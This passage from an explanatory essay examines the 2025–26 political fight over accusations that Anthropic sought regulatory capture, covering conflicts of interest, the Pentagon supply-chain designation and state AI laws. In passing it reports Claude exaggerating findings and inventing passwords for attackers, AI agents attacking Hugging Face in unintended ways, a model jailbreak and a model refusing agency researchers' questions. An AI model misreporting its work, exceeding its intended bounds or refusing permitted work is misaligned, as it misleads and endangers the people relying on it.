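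LeCun had some grounds for calling the report dubious, since several security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical details others needed to check its account or look for the same intruders. But his theory about the motive fits the report badly. The hackers had used Claude, a closed model that Anthropic runs on its own systems and monitors, so the story did little to make the case for closed models over open ones. In the report, Anthropic advised defenders to use AI more and companies to share information about threats. It also disclosed that Claude had often exaggerated its findings to the hackers and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work, which made the attack less frightening. LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta was the best-known American company giving away its models' weights.

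The charge of "fear-mongering" became harder to sustain in 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September Sacks still thought fears about AI were overblown, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." Breaking into one company is far from a catastrophe, so he may be right about the largest fears. But the agents pursued a goal in ways their makers never intended, which is the problem Amodei and Clark had been describing since the boat race. The attack doesn't prove that either man was sincere in October 2025, since people can turn out to be right about things they said for effect, but it does show that this part of their warning described a real problem.

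Sacks has also described frightening AI scenarios, and by December 2026 his disagreement with Anthropic was partly about which company to fear. In remarks that circulated that month, he said his biggest worry was that a company would train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein" and had Claude in mind.

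### Sacks's investments

On 30 November 2025 the *New York Times* published an investigation into Sacks's finances. *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) quotes its conclusion that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government job. *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of* (The Block, 2025) lists the main allegations: that Sacks had pushed to loosen limits on chip exports and taken part in the chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, that he had supported a cryptocurrency law from which a company in his portfolio stood to gain, that his office had raised the profile of his podcast, and that he hadn't fully disclosed his remaining investments.

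Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had already sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Fortune (2025). A White House memo in June 2025 indicated that he was also selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta, Axios (2025) reported. But Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report, found from public documents that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

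That number may be less damning than it sounds, because many software startups used AI in some way by 2025. Which companies he kept matters more to the accusation against Anthropic. He was selling his stakes in at least two of the few giant developers that SB 53 covers. State laws on how businesses use AI in hiring or health care could affect many of the startups in Craft's portfolio, and a moratorium would have stopped such laws. So his investments gave him a clear reason to want the state-law moratorium, which Anthropic opposed, and a much weaker reason to object to the California law, which Anthropic supported.

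Some of the holdings also brought him closer to Anthropic's markets. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by a watchdog group critical of him, lists the defence contractor Anduril and the startup Replit, which, like Anthropic, sells AI tools for writing software. Gizmodo points to Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Craft invested in a $22 million funding round for Vultron in July 2025, and the press release mentioned that the White House AI adviser had co-founded Craft. That suggests Vultron thought his position would impress people, but not that he did anything for the company in return.

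A criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless the government grants a waiver. The White House gave Sacks a waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and later one for AI. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, questioned the first waiver's finding that his remaining interests were "not so substantial" as to compromise his work. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that both were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous analysis and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance.

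Sacks denied all of it. He said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts. His lawyers wrote to the *Times* that he had complied with every step the office thought necessary and that some of the claims were "completely made up". He called the finished article a "nothing burger" and said it was a string of anecdotes that didn't support the headline, but the *Times* stood by it.

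Sacks's sales deserve the same credit as the revenue Anthropic gave up in China, because they cost him something. Someone who only wanted profit would probably not have taken an unpaid government job. But a waiver allows an official to work on a subject despite having a financial interest in it, so it can make Sacks's conduct legal without making him disinterested.

He also kept ties to his firm, Craft. As a special government employee, he could remain a general partner there and take pay from it. In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress asked him how many of his permitted 130 days he had used, as 167 business days had passed since the inauguration. Their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025) cites the explanations that he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley and that the White House counted only the days on which he did government work. The question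 was reasonable, but the letter gave no evidence that he had exceeded the limit.

None of the allegations in The Block's summary concerns Sacks's attacks on Anthropic, and nobody seems to have found that he criticised the company to help one he owned. By Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, the evidence against Sacks establishes an interest and an opportunity, about as much as he established against Anthropic.

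Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, defended Sacks on other grounds. She accepted that he and his friends would naturally profit if he did his job well, but thought this a minor drawback compared with having an adviser who understood the technology. A billionaire supporter summed it up for her as "No conflict, no interest." Sacks told her that think-tank intellectuals had little sense of how the industry works or how damaging their ideas might be. This is a fair argument, and Anthropic could make it too. Few people know more about frontier models than the people who build and sell them, so anyone who excuses Sacks's investments because of his expertise should also be prepared to hear out Amodei.

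### The other opponents of state rules

The interests of Sacks's allies are at least as easy to see. NPR reports that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for federal action against state AI laws, and Trump acted by executive order in December 2025. Marc Andreessen called a patchwork of 50 state laws "a startup killer", and his firm makes its money by investing in startups. OpenAI and Google would have had to obey the frontier laws, and they were competing with Anthropic for business customers. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia stood to lose sales in China, said Anthropic believed AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that claim "an outrageous lie".

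Craft's connections to the campaign went beyond Sacks. *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Utah company filing showing that Craft's president and chief operating officer were two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. The filing doesn't show that Sacks directed the group, but it makes his policy views harder to separate from his firm's.

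Interests don't predict everyone's position, however. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, praised Sacks warmly after the *Times* article and had clashed with Amodei over Amodei's warnings about jobs, though Salesforce's customers had been asking for Claude. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, opposed Sacks from within the president's movement and wanted a pause in the race to superintelligence. He told NPR that Sacks's judgement bothered him more than the conflicts of interest, and complained that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involved ten times as much regulation as AI did.

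Anthropic's defenders need the same scrutiny, since some have a stake in the company. Reid Hoffman is an investor, and so is Menlo Ventures, which published a survey that put Anthropic well ahead of OpenAI among business customers. OpenAI disputed the figures.

### When belief pays

People's beliefs often match their financial interests because they choose work that fits what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous is more likely than most to start a company devoted to making it safe, and someone who thinks startups drive progress is more likely to become a venture capitalist. Once they earn money from those views, changing their minds becomes unpleasant. An investor who came to favor strict regulation would have to rethink his portfolio, and a founder of Anthropic who decided that the dangers were exaggerated would have to explain the company's purpose.

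A profitable opinion is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning would help a company's business, and that a cynical company would issue it 90 percent of the time and a sincere one, because it believes the warning, 80 percent. Someone who first thought the two types equally likely should raise their estimate of cynicism only from 50 to 53 percent after hearing the warning. An act that costs the company money is stronger evidence. If a sincere company would delay a valuable model 60 percent of the time and a cynical one 20 percent, a delay should lower the estimate of cynicism from 50 to 25 percent. The calculation assumes that every company is wholly sincere or wholly cynical, which no real company is, but it shows why the six-week delay and Sacks's sales are more informative than anything either man said about his own motives.

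Sacks came close to accepting this in March 2026, when he acknowledged that Anthropic's motive might be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). He was less generous after Amodei's November essay, contrasting "Dario's high-minded words" with the "mercenary deeds" of Amodei's political operatives.

People who fear AI more than Sacks does have made a subtler criticism. Albergotti describes a debate between two of them, Liron Shapira and Rob Miles. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried, but he accused the company of "tractability washing", or making the problem look solvable. He argued that seeing careful people build powerful AI lets everyone else feel comfortable building it too. Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety, but he also thought it would be better if no company were moving towards superintelligence.

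They criticize the belief Anthropic depends on, that it is better for a cautious company to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. Its founders may be completely sincere in this belief, but it has also made them very rich. It justifies raising more money, building larger models and staying ahead of competitors, which a company with no concern for safety would also want to do.

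## What did the conflict cost Anthropic and its advocacy?

Anthropic's worst losses came from an argument over how the Pentagon could use Claude, which had little to do with regulation. The dispute over regulation probably weakened its influence in Washington somewhat and helped to stop at least one state bill of the kind it favoured. The table gives the main setbacks after October 2025 and the most likely cause of each.

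| Setback | What Anthropic lost | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Ground in a policy fight | A White House policy that predates the accusation |
| Permission for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, December 2025 | Ground in a policy fight | Disagreement over exports, and Nvidia's lobbying |
| White House letter against a Utah transparency bill, February 2026 | A possible ally for California and New York | The regulatory dispute |
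| Ban on federal use and supply-chain risk designation, February and March 2026 | Government customers and some contractors | Limits on military use, made worse by personal and political hostility |
| Export restrictions on two new models, June 2026 | Weeks of sales | A security flaw that the government said it had found |

### Amodei's visit to Washington

On 4 December 2025, seven weeks after Sacks's post, Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties. Anthropic told Jones that the conversations were "productive and substantive" (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, 2025). They covered AI policy, export controls and the importance of America and its allies winning the AI race. Anthropic could agree with Trump most easily on winning the race.

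The visit led to no publicly visible change in policy. A week later Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The same month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, although Chhabra had asked it not to. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, who had become close to the president. Huang discussed exports with Trump the same week Amodei met officials and senators.

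The White House had wanted to stop state AI laws since the spring, and Amodei had already been absent from Trump's dinner for technology executives in September, so it is hard to blame the October accusation for this. The accusation may have made his visit more awkward, but the policies he was arguing against predated it.

### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic's Pentagon contract broke down over the terms for using Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use it for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision.

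The Pentagon said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. If so, the term Anthropic insisted on, which would have banned such surveillance, would have made little difference unless the two sides came to disagree about what the law allows or the law changed. So the dispute was probably about who would decide in such a case.

The main events were:

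- **Late February 2026.** The talks failed. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries.
- **3 March.** Hegseth made the formal determination under two separate laws, barring Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain.
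- **4 March.** Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" to agreed language. The next day he wrote publicly that there was no active negotiation.
- **27 August.** Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations and permanently blocked it.
- **25 September.** A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one.
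- **By mid-November.** Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Michael's email is hard to reconcile with the designation. The Pentagon was nearly ready to sign a deal for Claude on 4 March, a day after the designation treated it as a danger to national security. The military also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Axios reported that some officials wanted to keep it because they credited Anthropic with much of America's lead over China in using AI for national defence.

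The two courts reached different results partly because they applied laws with different wording. The law before Judge Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, and an American company that argues openly about its contract is hard to describe as an adversary. The appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning without rejecting it.

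The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, held that FASCSA doesn't require bad intent. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials worried that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court also resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading FASCSA as also requiring malice.

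The ruling is open to criticism. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery, so the court relied on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates. Every software supplier has that much influence over its product. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now also be a supply-chain risk. The question is a good one, although the firm advises contractors who rely on such suppliers.

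For now, the Pentagon can order its contractors to stop using Claude on Pentagon work. They don't have to stop until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and the order doesn't clearly cover a contractor's ordinary office work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the restriction as in effect and to find out where they use Claude, directly or through a supplier. Some will presumably find it simpler to drop Claude altogether.

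### Did anyone connect this to the October accusation?

Sacks attacked Anthropic's political loyalty during the contract dispute, while he was still the White House adviser on AI. His post about the company's Biden-era hires appeared on 1 March 2026, two days before Hegseth's formal determination. The post is evidence of what Sacks thought of Anthropic, but he had no known part in the Pentagon's decision.

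The Pentagon gave a different reason, which concerned the use of Claude rather than SB 53. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was a risk because its terms of service forbade things the department needed, such as battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much wider than the two Anthropic had publicly fought over, so either he was exaggerating or the terms went further than the company had publicly said.

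The courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that it had acted "based on a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic, in violation of the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the company had engaged in protected speech and that the government had taken materially adverse action against it, but found "no causal connection" between the two. It said that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy on AI safety was not a factor.

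Lin found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about how AI should be used. Even if she was right, that wouldn't mean the designation was a punishment for seeking regulation. No official seems to have tied either designation to the claim of regulatory capture, and the published accounts of the two rulings don't mention it.

The contract dispute doesn't fully explain the government's response. A department that can't use Claude for weapons has a reason to buy another model, but Trump's February order also covered agencies that have no weapons. The White House at one point considered a further order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with a "God-complex", and Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. People involved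 in the talks told Axios that the two sides would have reached a deal without Hegseth and Amodei. The dispute began over limits on Claude's use, but personal and partisan dislike probably made the response much harsher than those limits required.

### The June restrictions

In June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure it complied. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flies Staff To Washington To Patch Up White House Dispute* (2026) reported that the company sent senior technical staff to the White House to get them back online.

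The government's stated reason for the restrictions was the jailbreak in Fable 5, and Anthropic's choice of engineers over lobbyists suggests that it also saw the problem as technical. After meeting Amodei at the G7 summit, Trump said he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat. He told Axios that the company had "behaved very responsibly" and hinted that he might ease the restrictions (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). The Commerce Department later lifted them.

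This is weak evidence that the administration punished Anthropic for lobbying. Amodei published his call for the government to have the power to block dangerous models that same month, and the restrictions ended anyway. But a company can hardly plan around a process in which a meeting with the president appears to matter so much. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the same thing could happen again.

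### A partial reconciliation

Relations had begun to improve before the June restrictions. By May, agencies were testing Mythos, which was useful for defending computer systems. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, told Axios that other agencies don't want a failed Pentagon negotiation to bind them.

Most of the friendlier statements about Anthropic came from outside the Pentagon. On 2 September, Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said Anthropic was "back on the right side". Later that month Trump attacked Amodei on social media, calling him a "perfect little angel", then met him alone at the White House before signing the Accord with him and five other executives. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the president said, "I have a lot of respect for Dario." The same day,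 Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Steve Bannon complained that the administration needed to coordinate its message.

In March Axios suggested that Anthropic might ease a settlement by donating to Trump Accounts, the president's programme of investment accounts for children. In November a source told Reuters that Tom Brown, a co-founder who had become the company's main link to the administration, would donate. The report, carried by the Standard as *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids* (2026), describes the gift as part of an effort to improve relations. Many wealthy people have given to the programme, and it may be a good cause, but the planned gift gives some support to Amodei's leaked complaint that the administration disliked his company because it hadn't donated.

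The order of events is the best evidence of what drove the conflict. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic asked for much stronger regulation than it had wanted when Sacks first accused it, yet its relations with the president improved. If regulation had been the main grievance, relations should have got worse. The Pentagon, which objected to Anthropic's limits on how its models could be used, had not softened.

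### What the government was worth

Contracts with federal agencies brought in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. The indirect cost could be larger. In March insiders predicted to Axios that a lasting blacklist would cost the company tens of billions of dollars over several years, including business lost from contractors and other firms that follow the Pentagon's lead. These insiders wanted both sides to settle, so they had a reason to make the stakes sound high.

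There is little sign of such a loss so far. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the company's sales rose almost fifteenfold, from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the later quarter, even though that quarter began a month after the designation and included the first weeks of the export restrictions. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier.

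Growth then slowed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, and calls that disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He blames models that customers liked less, data retention problems with Fable and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. He doesn't mention Washington as a cause. He admires the company's products and has no obligation to offer a political explanation, but he also can't observe any potential customers the conflict kept from contacting Anthropic.

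Anthropic described the political risk at length when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly so that investors can't sue them later. The filing describes what might happen, and Anthropic reported no specific sum that it had lost.

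One passage in Anthropic's IPO filing addresses the older quarrel. Anthropic wrote that its "public positions, stated values, policy advocacy, or statements by our executives" had drawn criticism from influential political figures, and that it might face selective enforcement, investigations or worse treatment in contracts and visa decisions. It named neither Trump nor Sacks. No company document comes closer to linking advocacy with official punishment, and this one presents the link only as a possibility. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, notes that the company still expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out.

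Investors bought the shares despite these warnings. The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion and initially raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous share offering, according to NDTV Profit's *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution': Trump Praises Anthropic's Record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17, and had fallen to about $88 by the next morning, when Michael gave his interview. Most of the fall came before he spoke, and investors were nervous about AI shares in general.

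### Lobbyists and elections

Anthropic responded to its difficulties partly by spending more on politics. The Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic's spending on lobbyists had "exploded" during the clash with the administration. The clash doesn't explain all of the increase, because the company was also growing very fast and had more business to discuss with the government.

Anthropic's largest known political gift was the $20 million it gave Public First Action in February 2026. Public First Action is part of a network that supports candidates who favour stricter AI rules. The network's main opponent was Leading the Future, a group of super PACs that wants light federal regulation. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

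Leading the Future began in August 2025, two months before Sacks's post, so the accusation didn't prompt its creation. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network raised $125 million in its first half-year. Its large donors included Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The table compares the two networks in the midterm elections, using figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

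| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Spent on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races still uncalled |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Anthropic's gift would cover about a third of Public First's spending. Leading the Future won more often, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who had little record on AI, so its success rate is a poor measure of its influence. Its clearest victory was the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a race where its opponents spent nearly twice as much.

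Public First helped elect two other candidates who had written state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California. It is hard to know how much its support mattered, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that both networks had largely withdrawn after the primaries, on which they spent $50.7 million. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

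The gift may have hurt Anthropic's reputation. A company that helps fund the campaign of the man who wrote SB 53 looks more like the railroads in Stigler's article than one that publishes an essay comparing AI to creatures in the dark. Anthropic could answer that Leading the Future was already spending heavily on the other side and that somebody had to oppose it. That is a fair defence, but the gift still gives critics a better example than any Sacks had in October 2025.

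### State laws after the executive order

In an order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld certain federal broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that a year later the administration's main attempts at preemption were still this order, the legislative outline of March 2026 and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute.

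New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month as the order, and Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring outside audits of large developers. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. All three governors are Democrats and had little reason to fear displeasing Trump.

The White House had more success where Republicans were in charge. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed a transparency bill that closely followed SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, but added child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The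 bill died in the Senate.

This setback is the one most closely related to the October argument. Clark and Amodei had defended SB 53 as a light law that spared startups. If the administration's concern had been the burden on small companies, it could have asked Fiefia to raise his thresholds. Instead it called the bill unfixable, which indicated that it didn't want even a narrow transparency law from a Republican state. A more conciliatory tone from Anthropic, or fewer Biden appointees on its staff, probably wouldn't have changed that.

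The defeat in Utah may be temporary. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with almost 70 percent of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill.

Colorado also retreated in May 2026, replacing its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one based on notices after xAI and the Justice Department had sued. This was a defeat for anyone who wants state regulation, but not for Anthropic, which hadn't backed the law.

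### What happened in Congress

Efforts in Congress to preempt state AI laws have gone badly since October 2025. When Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year preemption in June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked new state duties in three areas and left most other state law in place.

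In November, after Democrats won both houses, Trahan changed the terms again. She proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stay in force. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

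That is close to what Anthropic asked for in June 2026, when it said Congress should override as little state law as possible. It is further from the single national standard that Clark said he would prefer in October 2025, because a federal floor lets state laws continue to differ. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether such a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork. Anthropic can claim little credit for the change, because Trahan was responding to an election in which AI was unpopular.

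Anthropic's December 2025 loss on chips has turned out smaller than it looked. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November, House leaders from both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Most of the momentum came from a scandal at Nvidia, so their support also owed more to luck than to Anthropic's persuasion.

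Anthropic can also expect more attention from Congress. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, and incoming Democratic chairs promise hearings on AI companies' safety incidents. Some of that attention may be unwelcome, because Anthropic has had several such incidents.

### Did "regulatory capture" become the standard reply?

The accusation became a standard reply among investors and conservative commentators. Sacks repeated it in March, August and September 2026, and Yann LeCun and Erick Erickson each made versions of it. A week after the share sale, Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, accused the company of shaping the industry's rules to serve its own interests. The accusation had originally been about startups. Wilcox cited the hires of Chhabra and Kelly again, but he put more weight on chip controls and on Anthropic's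 suspicion of open-weight models, which compete with Claude.

Legislators and lobbyists seem to use the accusation much less. At a debate on preemption in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, argued that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on smaller businesses and might drive some services out of a state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports no comment from him about Anthropic's motives. He made Sacks's argument about startups without the accusation, which was probably wise because his group's members include large technology companies.

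No poll seems to have included a question about the phrase, so polling can't show how far it has spread. Polls do suggest that the phrase had little chance of winning over the public. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. People who already fear AI are unlikely to be angry with a company for warning about it, though they may distrust the company for building it.

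That distrust is a risk for Anthropic, because politicians who campaign against AI companies don't always distinguish between them. Greg Casar, chair of the House Progressive Caucus, promised after the election to protect Americans from "AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), a group that includes Amodei. But when legislators have accused the industry of bending the law to its own advantage, they have mostly meant preemption. The 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" a federal block on state laws by asking courts to strike those laws down.
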